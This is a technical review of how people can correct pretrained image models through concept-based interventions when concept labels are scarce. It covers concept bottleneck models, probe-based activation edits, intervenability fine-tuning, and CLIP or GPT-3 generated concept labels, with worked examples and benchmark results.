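# Concept-based interventions on pretrained models when concept labels are scarce or unavailable

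## What is a concept intervention, and why are labels scarce?

A concept-based intervention is a change that a person makes to a neural network's internal estimate of a concept in order to change the network's final answer. A concept is a property that a person can recognise in the input and name, such as a yellow belly on a bird or fluid in a lung. Suppose a radiologist uses a network to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and notices that it has scored an image artefact as a bone spur. With most networks she could only accept or ignore the grade, but if the network supports interventions, she can set the bone-spur score to zero and get a new grade.

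Models that used named properties to recognise faces and animals existed by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Interest revived when *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) showed that modern networks could use named concepts with little or no loss of accuracy. However, the method requires expensive concept labels, which record whether each concept is present in each training example. The large pretrained models now in common use almost never come with such labels.

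### Activations, backbones, heads and probes

An image classifier is a chain of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and computes another list from it. The first list holds the pixel values, and the last holds a score for each possible answer. The lists in between are the network's activations. They can hold a lot of information about the image even if no single number in them matches a named property.

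Most people start with a backbone, a network already trained on a large general dataset, rather than train the whole model from scratch. They attach a head, the last part of the model, which turns activations into a prediction for their task. They may then keep adjusting the backbone's weights (the learned numbers that determine what each layer computes) or leave them fixed, in which case the backbone is frozen. Koh and colleagues started their bird classifier from a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and kept adjusting its weights.

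A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input and predicts a concept. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activations. If a probe can predict "yellow belly" accurately, the activations contain that information in an accessible form. Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to an ordinary bird classifier and got about 9% of the concept values wrong, compared with 3% for models that had learned the concepts during training. They also raised a bigger problem, which is that even a good probe doesn't show how to alter the activations so that one concept changes and the others stay the same.

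### CLIP and the shared space for images and text

A vision-language model (VLM) learns from images and text together, and can output a score for how well a description fits an image, or a yes-or-no answer. CLIP, the most important VLM for this report, learned from 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*).

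CLIP has one part that turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow, and another that turns text into a vector of the same length. A batch of N image-text pairs gives N true matches and N² − N mismatches, and CLIP is trained to give the matches a high cosine similarity and the mismatches a low one. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, with 1 for the same direction. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, which gives more than a billion mismatches per batch.

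The result is a shared space in which a photograph of a yellow-bellied bird should lie near the words "a bird with a yellow belly". Anyone can therefore type a description and get a rough score for how well it fits an image, without labelling any examples. Radford and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs this way, by comparing each one with descriptions of the possible classes. They matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images it was trained on. That accuracy is for naming objects, so it doesn't establish whether the scores are trustworthy for a leg colour or a clinical finding.

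### The concept bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts concepts from the input and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone, which is why they are called a bottleneck. In the notation of Koh and colleagues, a function *g* maps the input *x* to a list of concept scores, and a function *f* maps those scores to the answer, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). To build a CBM from an existing network, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to have one number per concept and add a penalty for concept scores that disagree with the labels.

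Each training example *i* therefore consists of an input *x*, an answer *y* and a list of concept labels *c*. The joint version of the training picks *f* and *g* together so as to minimise

$$\sum_i \Big[\, L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the loss for wrong answers, and the second is the loss for wrong concepts, summed over every concept *j*. λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels lose their influence and the model becomes an ordinary classifier. A very large λ amounts to training *g* on the concepts first and then training *f* on *g*'s scores, which Koh and colleagues call sequential training. They also tried independent training, where *f* learns from the true concept labels and receives predicted concepts only at test time. A known problem with joint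 training is leakage, where the concept scores can pick up information that helps predict the answer but is unrelated to the named concept.

The restriction had little effect on accuracy. On bird identification, the joint model got the species wrong 19.9% of the time, against 17.5% for the ordinary network with the same layers. On knee X-rays, it did slightly better than the ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

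### One correction, worked through

Take a CBM with two concepts and two species. For some photograph the concept scores are 0.2 for "yellow belly" and 0.9 for "black crown". The head computes

- species A: 3 × yellow + 1 × crown = 3 × 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.5
- species B: 2 × crown = 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

and the prediction is B. A birdwatcher looks at the photograph, sees that the belly is plainly yellow, and replaces 0.2 with 1. Species A now scores 3 + 0.9 = 3.9, species B still scores 1.8, and the prediction changes to A. This is a correction: an intervention on one input that replaces a predicted concept value with the value a person supplies. (Any belly score above 0.3 would have been enough.)

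People often can't correct a predicted bird species directly because they don't know the right one. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives the standard justification for correcting concepts instead, that black wings are easier to judge than a bird's species. The case is less obvious in medicine, since a doctor can overrule the model's diagnosis directly. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) concede this in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, but reply that the link between findings and diagnosis is often nonlinear and the user may not know its form. The doctor then supplies the findings, and the model combines them into a diagnosis.

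A correction changes a number inside the model and implies nothing about cause and effect in the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, knee swelling may not cause arthritis, but if the two occur together, giving the model the true value for swelling can still improve its arthritis grade.

Unlike the toy model, some real models have no fixed range for concept scores. In two of the three training schemes for birds, the head of Koh and colleagues' model takes raw scores with no maximum or minimum, so setting a concept to 1 has no meaning. They instead used the 95th percentile of that concept's training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They admit this choice is ad hoc and suspect it partly explains why corrections helped those models less.

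### Corrections and weight edits

The birdwatcher could also have got the same result by reducing species B's weight on "black crown" from 2 to 1. B then scores 0.9 on this photograph and A wins with its original 1.5. But this is a weight edit, an intervention on the model's weights, so it affects every input. For example, another photograph, which really does show species B, might score 0.1 for yellow belly and 0.95 for black crown. B wins by 1.9 to 1.25 before the edit, but A wins by 1.25 to 0.95 after it, so the model now misclassifies a bird it had classified correctly.

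Weight edits suit recurring faults, such as a head that relies on a concept it should ignore. A doctor who sees one patient at a time is better served by corrections made for individual cases. Laguna and colleagues make this distinction when they contrast their "instance-specific" interventions with earlier work on pretrained networks. A method's success at one kind of intervention can be weak evidence about how well it does the other.

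### The intervention curve

Researchers measure how much corrections help by plotting an intervention curve, which shows prediction quality against the number of concepts corrected. The corrections are usually made by a program rather than a person. The program copies the true value of one concept from the dataset's labels into the model, then of two, then of three, and records the accuracy over the whole test set each time.

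On knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that correcting just two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, several groups of related concepts had to be right before the gain was large. One likely reason is that they corrected the groups in random order, so many corrections had no bearing on the bird in question. Raising "black crown" from 0.9 to 1 in the toy example is a correction of this sort. It is accurate, and it increases B's lead over A from 0.3 to 0.4.

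Giving a model the true concept values can even increase its error, as it did slightly when Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with λ at only 0.01. Accuracy before any correction is therefore a poor predictor of how corrections will affect a model. These curves also overstate the benefit of corrections, as Koh and colleagues say of their bird results, because the simulated expert never misjudges a concept.

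### Why the labels run short

The first obstacle is the number of labels a CBM needs, one for every pair of input and concept. According to *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026), a task with *m* concepts therefore costs *m* times as much to annotate. The standard bird dataset is small by current standards, with 11,788 photographs, but labelling each one for 312 attributes took nearly 3.7 million judgements.

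Crowdworkers can label pictures of birds, but clinical concepts require a specialist. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) describes expert concept labels as "often unavailable and expensive to obtain". Even a large organised study can have missing labels. For the knee X-rays, radiologists recorded most of the detailed findings only for participants who had arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, the researchers filled in zeros, assuming that a finding nobody had looked for was absent.

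Concept labels can still be worth collecting. On the knee data, Koh and colleagues matched the ordinary network's performance using about a quarter of the training examples, and they argue that a doctor already looking at an image can label a few findings with modest extra effort. This helps people assembling a new medical dataset, but not those working with an existing model.

Most models of interest have already been trained. CLIP learned from web text, which covers only what its writers chose to mention. Labelling its 400 million images for even 112 bird concepts would take about 45 billion entries. Many users also can't retrain these models. Laguna and colleagues left the CBM out of their tests on the backbone of the image generator Stable Diffusion because they did not have the resources to retrain a network of that size. Automatic annotation doesn't entirely remove the problem. *Learning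 Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses it, but annotates only 1,000 images per concept because labelling the full dataset was computationally infeasible.

### The benchmark datasets

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of datasets that happen to have concept labels.

CUB, the bird dataset, covers 200 species, and its technical report, *CUB 200 2011*, sorts the 312 attributes into 28 groups such as belly colour. Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), which *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) introduced, has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes recorded once per kind. *CheXpert* (2019) presents 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, with 14 observations marked positive, negative or uncertain. MIMIC-CXR, another chest X-ray dataset, has 377,110 images with labels for the same 14 observations, according to *CheXbert* (2020).

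CUB is the most common dataset in work on concept bottleneck models. Skirzyński and colleagues counted the datasets in 123 papers on these models since 2020 and found CUB in 72 of them, AwA2 in 22 and CheXpert in 7. But CUB's labels are unreliable, because a single crowdworker with no special knowledge of birds annotated each photograph. To reduce the noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, gave every bird of that species the same labels, and dropped the rare attributes, which left 112 concepts. Most later work does the same. However, the voted labels may describe parts of a bird that a photograph doesn't show, such as the tail of a bird photographed from the front. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the voted labels with the original ones and found that they agree on only about 82%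 of image–concept pairs.

The chest X-ray labels have a different weakness. A program extracted them from radiologists' reports, so they record what the radiologist mentioned, which can differ from what the image shows.

### Three degrees of scarcity

How much is missing varies, and the remedy depends on it.

In the mildest case of label scarcity, there is an agreed concept set (the list of concepts the method works with) and a person has labelled a small part of the data. Laguna and colleagues assume this case and require only a small labelled validation set. Debole and colleagues use labels for as little as 1% of the data.

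In the next case there are concept names but no labels. A specialist or a language model can write the list of names, and a VLM such as CLIP then scores each image against each name. The scores serve as surrogate labels, which are concept labels that come from a model instead of a person. They cost little but are less reliable than an expert's labels, so Debole and colleagues use a few human labels alongside the VLM.

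In the hardest case, there are no concept names or labels, only the pretrained network. *AnyBottle* (2026) starts from this case, with a frozen backbone and a pool of candidate concepts found without supervision, for instance by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Such features can support accurate predictions before anyone knows what they represent, but a person who wants to correct one first has to work out what it means.

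## How can a small labelled set make a pretrained network correctable?

An ordinary network has no number for "yellow belly" that a person could overwrite. Laguna and colleagues showed in 2024 that a person can still correct such a network if a small set of examples has concept labels. Their method uses these examples to learn how the network's activations encode each concept. It then changes the activations for one input until the concepts they encode match what the person sees. If this doesn't change the network's answer, a person can use the same examples to retrain its head.

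### Editing activations through a probe

The method first splits the network at one of its layers. The layers up to that point turn the input *x* into activations *z*, and the layers after it, called the head *f*, turn *z* into an answer. Neither part needs concept labels for its original training. Laguna and colleagues use the small labelled set, which they call the validation set, to train a probe *q* that predicts all the concepts from *z*.

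In their illustration, a network classifies a photograph of a grizzly bear as an otter. The user looks at the probe's readings, sees that several are wrong, and supplies better values. Call the full list of concept values *c′*. In the experiments, any concept that the simulated user doesn't correct keeps the value that the probe predicted. The method then looks for new activations *z′* that minimise

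$$\lambda\, L_C\big(q(z'),\, c'\big) \;+\; d(z, z')$$

The first term is the concept loss, which is large when the probe's readings of *z′* disagree with the user's values. The second is the distance between the new activations and the old ones, usually the straight-line distance. The weight λ sets how much agreement with the user matters compared with staying close to the original activations. (It is unrelated to the λ in CBM training.) The search starts from *z* and takes small steps that reduce the objective. This takes seconds on a graphics processor, even for a whole batch of images. Feeding *z′* into the unchanged head then gives the new answer, *f*(*z′*).

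The distance term is there because a huge number of activation vectors would satisfy the probe, and most of them would be unrelated to this photograph. Staying close to *z* preserves most of what the network has computed about the image, including features nobody has named. This is the main difference from a CBM, whose head receives only the concept scores.

### A worked example in two dimensions

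The calculation is easy to follow if the activations consist of just two numbers and there is only one concept. Let the probe be linear, so that its reading is the weighted sum *w*·*z*, and use squared error for the concept loss and squared distance for *d*. Setting the gradient to zero then gives an exact answer in place of a search:

$$z' = z + \frac{\lambda\,(t - w\cdot z)}{1 + \lambda |w|^2}\; w$$

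Here *t* is the reading the user wants. The edit moves the activations along the probe's direction *w*, and moves them further when the current reading is further from *t*.

Take *w* = (1, 2) and *z* = (1, 0). The probe's output is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1, which we can take to mean that the concept is present. The user says it is absent, so *t* = −1. With λ = 1, the fraction is −2/6 = −1/3, and the new activations are (1, 0) − (1/3)(1, 2) ≈ (0.67, −0.67). The probe's output is now about −0.67. The distance penalty keeps it from reaching −1. As λ grows, the activations approach (0.6, −0.8), where the output is −1.

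The edit's effect on the prediction depends on the head. A head with weights (1, 1.5) gives 1 before the edit and 0.67 − 1 = −0.33 after it, so the prediction flips if the output's sign determines the class. A head with weights (2, −1) gives 2 before the edit and 1.33 + 0.67 = 2 after it. Its weights are at right angles to *w* (2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0), so no value of *t* or λ will change its output.

Both heads receive the same activations, and the probe can read the concept perfectly from either network, but the second network does not use the concept to compute its answer. A correction made through a probe can only work if the head's output depends on the direction the probe has found.

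### Does the network use what the probe reads?

Researchers who study language models had run into this problem earlier. In causal probing, they edit a model's activations to find out whether it uses a property such as grammatical number. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) tested several of these methods on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. The model had to choose between "locks" and "lock" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door". An edit that changes "boy" from singular to plural in the activations should make "lock" more likely.

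Each edit received two scores, both from probes that had no part in making it. Completeness measures how fully the target property has changed to the intended value, and selectivity measures how little other properties have changed. The overall score, reliability, is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either one is low. An edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.1 gets only 0.18.

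Canby and colleagues found a trade-off between completeness and selectivity, and no method was reliable at every layer. Edits that set a property to a new value did much better than edits meant to erase it, which is encouraging for concept corrections because they also set new values. Linear methods were more reliable in later layers, and nonlinear methods were more reliable in early and middle layers.

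The toy example shows why an edit may not be selective. Suppose a second property equals the first of the two activations. The edit above lowers it from 1 to 0.67, although the user said nothing about it. Laguna and colleagues partly guard against this by including the predicted values of the uncorrected concepts in *c′* and penalising changes to them. For properties outside the concept set, only the distance term limits such changes. The experiments measure whether the final answer improves, not whether the edit was selective.

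*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) does without the probe, because a probe's boundary may not match the way the model uses a property. Instead, the method moves the activations in whichever direction most increases the score of the desired next word relative to the current one. On two grammar benchmarks, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M, it was more reliable than earlier methods by the same harmonic-mean measure.

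But their method requires the user to know the output they want. A doctor who can see fluid in a lung but is unsure of the diagnosis has no target output to give. The method can also change the output without changing the concept. In the toy example, moving *z* from (1, 0) to (0, 0.5) follows the weights of the second head and changes its output from 2 to −0.5, but the probe's output is 1 both before and after.

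The same kind of edit can serve as a test before anyone relies on corrections. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) removes concept directions from an image classifier's activations and records how this changes the margin between two similar classes, such as beagle and English foxhound. If removing a concept barely changes the margin, correcting that concept is unlikely to help much in telling those two classes apart.

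### Intervenability

Laguna and colleagues put a number on how much a network benefits from corrections. They call it intervenability, and define it as the average fall in prediction loss that the corrections produce:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,L_Y\big(f(z),\, y\big) \;-\; L_Y\big(f(z'),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the loss with the original activations, and the second is the loss with the edited ones. The average is over the examples and the corrections *c′*, which come from a chosen strategy, such as setting a random half of the concepts to their true values. The definition is the same for a CBM, except that the corrected concept scores go straight into the head, without a search for *z′*.

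Suppose the right output in the toy example is −1 and the loss is squared error. For the head (1, 1.5), the correction lowers the loss from 4 to 0.44, so this example contributes 3.56 to the average. For the head (2, −1), the loss is 9 before and after the correction, so the example contributes nothing. The value can also be negative. If the right output were 2, the same correction would raise the first head's loss from 1 to 5.44.

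When a fixed number of concepts is chosen at random, intervenability is the gap between the loss at the start of the intervention curve and the loss at that number of concepts. Because it is defined by a formula, it can be used in training as well as to compare trained models.

A low value isn't always a fault. As Laguna and colleagues note, a good network should ignore concepts that don't help predict the answer, and a network whose activations already capture the concepts almost perfectly gains little from having them supplied again. The value also depends on who or what makes the corrections. The definition can include a strategy that supplies false concept values, and their appendix has an example in which edited concepts change a correct prediction of "grizzly bear" to "polar bear".

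### Fine-tuning the head

If a network ignores the concepts, the obvious remedy is to train it for higher intervenability. Doing this directly has a flaw, which is that the gap between the two losses also grows if the uncorrected predictions get worse. Laguna and colleagues therefore combine it with the ordinary prediction loss. In the simplest version the two uncorrected terms cancel:

$$L_Y\big(f(z), y\big) - \Big[L_Y\big(f(z), y\big) - L_Y\big(f(z'), y\big)\Big] = L_Y\big(f(z'), y\big)$$

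So in practice they train the network to give the right answer from edited activations. Their general version puts a weight of β on the loss after correction and 1 − β on the loss before it, but all the main experiments use β = 1.

Each round of training takes a batch from the labelled set, picks half the concepts at random, and sets them to their true values. It then searches for *z′* as before and adjusts the head to reduce its error on *z′*. For example, if the right output is again −1, the head that ignored the concept, with weights (2, −1), outputs 2 on the edited activations, an error of 3. One step of size 0.1 down the gradient of the squared error changes the weights to (1.6, −0.6), which are no longer at right angles to *w*. The correction now moves the output from 1.6 to 1.47, and further steps on other examples can increase this small effect.

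Fine-tuning changes only the head. The layers before the split, which produce the activations *z*, stay fixed, so every input gives the same *z* as before. The probe therefore stays valid without refitting during training, and other tasks that use the same activations are unaffected. However, fine-tuning can't add a concept that the activations don't contain. Like any weight edit, it can also change the network's answers on inputs that nobody corrects.

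### Synthetic data and the 50-example result

The first tests used artificial data, so the researchers could control how much of the answer the concepts explained. Each of the 50,000 examples had 1,500 input numbers, 30 yes-or-no concepts and a yes-or-no answer. In the complete version, the answer depended on those 30 concepts alone. In the incomplete version, it depended on 120 concepts, 90 of them hidden from the models.

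With complete concepts, corrections helped the untuned network but helped a CBM considerably more, as expected, since the data had exactly the structure a CBM assumes. Fine-tuning for intervenability brought the network roughly level with the CBM. With incomplete concepts, the untuned network outperformed the CBM, and fine-tuning made corrections more effective while keeping that lead. A post-hoc CBM, which puts a layer of concept scores and a new head on the frozen backbone, got worse when corrected. Laguna and colleagues suggest leakage as a possible cause.

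Corrections to the fine-tuned network were still useful when the labelled set was cut to 0.5% of the original validation set, which is 50 of its 10,000 examples, or 1,500 individual concept labels. The post-hoc CBM and a CBM trained on the same few examples both lost much more of the benefit from corrections as the labelled set shrank.

This is the best evidence that the method works with very few labels, but it comes only from synthetic data with complete concepts. The labelled sets for real images were much larger, at about 7,500 animal photographs (20% of AwA2) and about 5,400 X-rays (10% of the MIMIC-CXR images used). These are small compared with the training sets, but having specialists label 5,400 X-rays from scratch would still be expensive for a hospital.

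### Animals, birds and surrogate labels

On AwA2, untuned networks benefited from corrections, and networks fine-tuned for intervenability did better than CBMs. AwA2 is an easy dataset because every animal of a species has the same concept labels, and all the methods started with near-perfect scores. Fine-tuning also made corrections considerably more effective on CUB. However, before any corrections, the fine-tuned network was visibly worse than the original, which Laguna and colleagues attributed to a weak association between the bird concepts and what the network had learned. A user who rarely corrects anything would have been better off with the original network.

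Most of these networks were "pretrained" only in the sense that they had already learned the task without concept labels. For AwA2, CUB and the X-rays, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 from random weights. The tests on CIFAR-10 (60,000 small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet are closest to the situation of someone with a large general-purpose model. Both used the backbone of Stable Diffusion, and fine-tuning took between ten minutes and an hour.

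Neither dataset has human concept labels, so the experiments used surrogate labels from CLIP for concepts proposed by GPT-3, a language model. Corrections improved the untuned networks, and improved the fine-tuned ones more. But the corrections, which were meant to simulate an expert's, were the same CLIP labels, so the results show that the networks can make use of those labels. Whether a person's corrections would help as much depends on how often they match CLIP's labels.

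### Chest X-rays

The X-ray tests are the most informative because they are the only ones in which the method failed without fine-tuning. They used 54,276 images from MIMIC-CXR, one per patient, excluding any with uncertain labels. The network predicted whether an image showed any finding, and the other 13 labels, such as fracture, pneumonia and pleural effusion, served as concepts.

Untuned networks did not benefit from corrections, but networks fine-tuned for intervenability did, and they outperformed the CBM both before and after corrections. Correcting the post-hoc CBM helped slightly, made no difference or did harm. The results on CheXpert, which comes from a different hospital, followed the same pattern.

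The table gives the AUROCs that Laguna and colleagues report before any corrections. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The synthetic column is for complete concepts.

| Model | Synthetic | AwA2 | CIFAR-10 | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned network | 0.686 | 0.996 | 0.879 | 0.789 |
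| CBM | 0.713 | 0.988 | not trained | 0.765 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 0.707 | 0.996 | 0.888 | 0.801 |
| Fine-tuned with concepts as extra inputs | 0.682 | 0.996 | 0.876 | 0.773 |
| Fine-tuned to predict concepts as well | 0.687 | 0.997 | 0.870 | 0.785 |
| Fine-tuned for intervenability | 0.695 | 0.996 | 0.873 | 0.808 |

Before any corrections, the fine-tuned network scores 0.808 on MIMIC-CXR and the CBM scores 0.765. The untuned network already scored 0.789, so more than half of that gap existed before fine-tuning. The post-hoc CBM's 0.801 is within one standard deviation of the top score, so any clear advantage of fine-tuning over a post-hoc CBM has to appear after corrections. Still, the fine-tuned network outscored the CBM with about one-eighth as many concept-labelled images, since the CBM needed concept labels for all of its roughly 43,000 training images.

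The untuned networks' failure to respond to corrections seems to stem from the head rather than the probe. The probe's average AUROC for the concepts was only 0.743, but corrections started to work after fine-tuning even though that figure was essentially unchanged, at 0.744. The toy example had a similar problem, since the head's weights were at right angles to the probe. Laguna and colleagues similarly suggest that the original predictions may not have relied much on these findings.

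A more sceptical reading is that fine-tuning only teaches the head to pick up the expert's answers from the edited activations, which would make the edit an indirect way of giving the network extra inputs. The researchers tested something close to this by fine-tuning a head on the activations plus the concept values, with 0.5 for unknown values. This head did worse than one fine-tuned for intervenability, so the way the concepts enter the network seems to matter.

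The task also makes corrections look especially effective, because a doctor who confirms a fracture has nearly settled whether there is a finding. The diagnoses that justify correcting concepts are far more complicated. But the easy task makes the failure of the untuned networks more striking, because they gained nothing from information that almost gave them the answer.

Fine-tuning also made the predicted probabilities on the X-rays more accurate. The Brier score, which measures their error, fell from 0.444 to 0.314. The post-hoc CBM did slightly better, at 0.301, so this improvement isn't specific to training for intervenability.

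### Sensitivity to the settings

Corrections had more effect on untuned networks at higher values of λ, as expected, because λ determines how closely the edit follows the user and the simulated user is always right. But higher values also make the edited activations less realistic. On the synthetic data, most edited activations at λ = 0.2 stayed among those that real inputs produce, but at λ = 0.4 many fell outside them. The main experiments used 0.8. An untuned head may therefore receive activations unlike any in its training data, and some of the benefit of fine-tuning could come from training the head on such activations.

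With cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, corrections slightly lowered the untuned network's AUROC on AwA2, while fine-tuned networks did as well as they had with ordinary distance. On both AwA2 and the synthetic data, corrections to untuned networks were more effective with nonlinear probes than with linear ones. This seems to conflict with Canby and colleagues' finding that linear edits are more reliable in later layers, since the edits here were made close to the output. But the two studies used different kinds of network and measured different things.

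Laguna and colleagues say that their choices of probe, correction strategy and settings need more investigation. They used one fixed strategy throughout fine-tuning and suggest that learning the strategy, or training the whole network along with the probe, might work better. They also warn that the method only makes sense if the activations are correlated with the concepts and the probe can predict the concepts accurately. Otherwise an edit is likely to be spurious and may do harm.

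### A module that leaves every weight alone

*AnyCBMs* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) doesn't require searching for *z′* or retraining the head. It attaches a small module to a trained network. The first half predicts concepts from the activations at some layer, and the second half turns those concepts back into activations, which continue through the original network. To make a correction, the user changes a concept value before it reaches the second half.

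On CUB, the network with the module attached had an AUROC of 90.3%, against 90.5% for the network alone, and it responded to corrections similarly to an ordinary CBM. In another test, the researchers trained the network on coloured images of handwritten digits and the module on grey ones that had concept labels. The combined model was 98.6% accurate on the coloured digits, the same as the original network, while a CBM trained only on the grey digits reached 74.4%. The concept labels can therefore come from a somewhat different dataset, which is useful when the original training data has none.

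Everything in the module has to pass through the concepts, so whatever they leave out is lost. If it receives *k* yes-or-no values, it can produce at most 2*ᵏ* different sets of activations. An edit that stays close to *z* avoids this problem. The evidence for the module is also limited. Dominici and colleagues used only digits and birds, and they tested corrections by adding random noise to the activations and then supplying the true concepts. This doesn't show whether the module can fix mistakes that a network makes without added noise. They believe that the module needs less data than the original network, but they didn't test how little is enough.

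### Extensions since 2024

Later work has mostly built on the idea of correctable models rather than repeating these experiments, and the X-ray results appear to rest on the original paper alone. One line of work deals with the concepts that the user leaves uncorrected. In Laguna and colleagues' experiments, these concepts keep their predicted values even if the correction makes those values implausible. If a radiologist says that the lung is clear, for example, a high pneumonia score should fall too.

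*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds this behaviour to a CBM that has already been trained. It learns a covariance matrix, a table of how the concepts vary together, and uses it to update related concepts after each correction. Only this component needs training, and the resulting models responded better to corrections than the ordinary CBM did. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the idea to incomplete concept sets. It adds 20 unnamed variables to hold information that the concepts miss, and a correction can update those too. Both methods start from a model with a concept layer, so they still need the labels that a CBM needs.

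Corrections may not work as well on inputs unlike the training data. *V-CEM* (2025) tested this for concept embedding models, a variant of the CBM that represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score. These models were more accurate than CBMs on familiar data, but their response to corrections was much weaker on unfamiliar data. The paper proposes a modified version that stays responsive on unfamiliar data. Laguna and colleagues always trained and tested on the same dataset. A probe fitted at one hospital might predict concepts wrongly from the activations at another, and the edit would then push the activations in the wrong direction even if the doctor's correction was right.

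Laguna and colleagues also hoped to apply their measure to generative models, which produce images or text instead of a class. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) makes these models correctable, though its method is closer to the added module of Dominici and colleagues. It trains an autoencoder that turns a generator's internal activations into concepts and back again, using labels from another model. To correct a concept, it swaps the scores for "present" and "absent", so the new values stay in the usual range and nobody has to decide how far to move them. The autoencoder also has an unnamed part that represents whatever the concepts leave out, which corrections leave unchanged.

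## How can text take the place of concept labels?

Even the smallest probe needs a few dozen examples with concept labels. Text can remove this need by replacing the human work of writing the concept set and labelling the images.

The concept list and the labels can come from different sources. A radiologist can write the list and have a VLM do the labelling, or a language model can write a list that people then use for labelling. If the list lacks a concept that the task requires, labelling can't add it. Even when a concept is well chosen, poor labelling can produce a score that measures something else.

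### Writing the concept set

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, took their concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. For each class, they looked up what it is, what it has, what it is part of, what it is made of and its properties. The entry for "cat" includes whiskers, four legs and sharp claws. This produced 206 concepts for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 527 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset. But everyday facts are of little help in telling one species of tern from another.

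In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 to list, for each class, the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. This gave 9,087 concepts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They cut these to 4,380 by deleting phrases longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, phrases that CLIP matched only weakly to the training images, and concepts that the finished model had failed to learn.

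They also deleted phrases too close in meaning to a class name, to avoid explanations like "this is a cat because it is a cat". This filter also matters for interventions, because correcting a concept that amounts to the class name simply overrules the prediction. The filters made almost no difference to accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the model scored 86.3% with all of them and 86.6% with none.

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, put more effort into choosing among the phrases. Their method, LaBo, collects 500 GPT-3 sentences per class, splits them into short phrases and strips out the class names. From the candidates *S* for a class, it then picks a subset *C* (50 phrases by default) that scores highly on

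$$\alpha \sum_{c \in C} D(c) \;+\; \beta \sum_{s \in S} \max_{c \in C} \cos(s, c)$$

The first term rewards phrases that CLIP matches to few classes. To compute *D*, LaBo takes the share of a phrase's total similarity that goes to each class, multiplies each share by its logarithm, and adds up the results. With two classes, a phrase that splits 0.9 to 0.1 gets about −0.33 and one that splits evenly gets −0.69, so the more distinctive phrase scores higher. The second term rewards variety by comparing every candidate with the closest phrase already in the subset, so once "yellow belly" is included, "yellow underside" adds little.

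Averaged over 11 datasets, this selection gave 63.0% accuracy with one training image per class, compared with 59.2% for phrases picked at random. With the full training sets, the gap shrank to 0.6 percentage points (85.7% compared with 85.1%).

Language models also write phrases that describe things a picture can't show. LaBo's top three phrases for the Arctic tern include "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia". When Yang and colleagues showed annotators photographs of a class along with one of its highly weighted phrases, the annotators judged that only 24% of the photographs on average fit the phrase, partly because the CIFAR images are blurry. On ImageNet, GPT-3's phrases still did better on this test than phrases from Wikipedia or the dictionary database WordNet.

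### Concepts as directions

A post-hoc CBM gives each concept a direction in the frozen backbone's activations. If *f*(*x*) is the list of activations for an image and *c*ᵢ is the vector for concept *i*, the concept score is

$$s_i(x) = \frac{f(x)\cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i \rVert^2}$$

Each concept's score measures how far the activations extend along that concept's direction. A sparse linear head then turns the scores into a prediction. Most of its weights are zero, so a person can see which concepts each class relies on.

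Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer two sources for the vectors. One is an auxiliary dataset, a separate set of images that already has concept labels. For each concept, they fit a linear classifier to 50 images with the concept and 50 without it, and use the direction perpendicular to its boundary as the vector. For skin lesions, they took eight concepts from another dermatology dataset and got an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that a concept may look different in the auxiliary images, so its direction may not suit the new task.

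A concept's direction can also come from text. CLIP turns the word "stripes" into a vector, which serves as the concept's direction without any example images. This only works if the backbone is CLIP's own image encoder, because the activations of other networks don't share a space with CLIP's text vectors.

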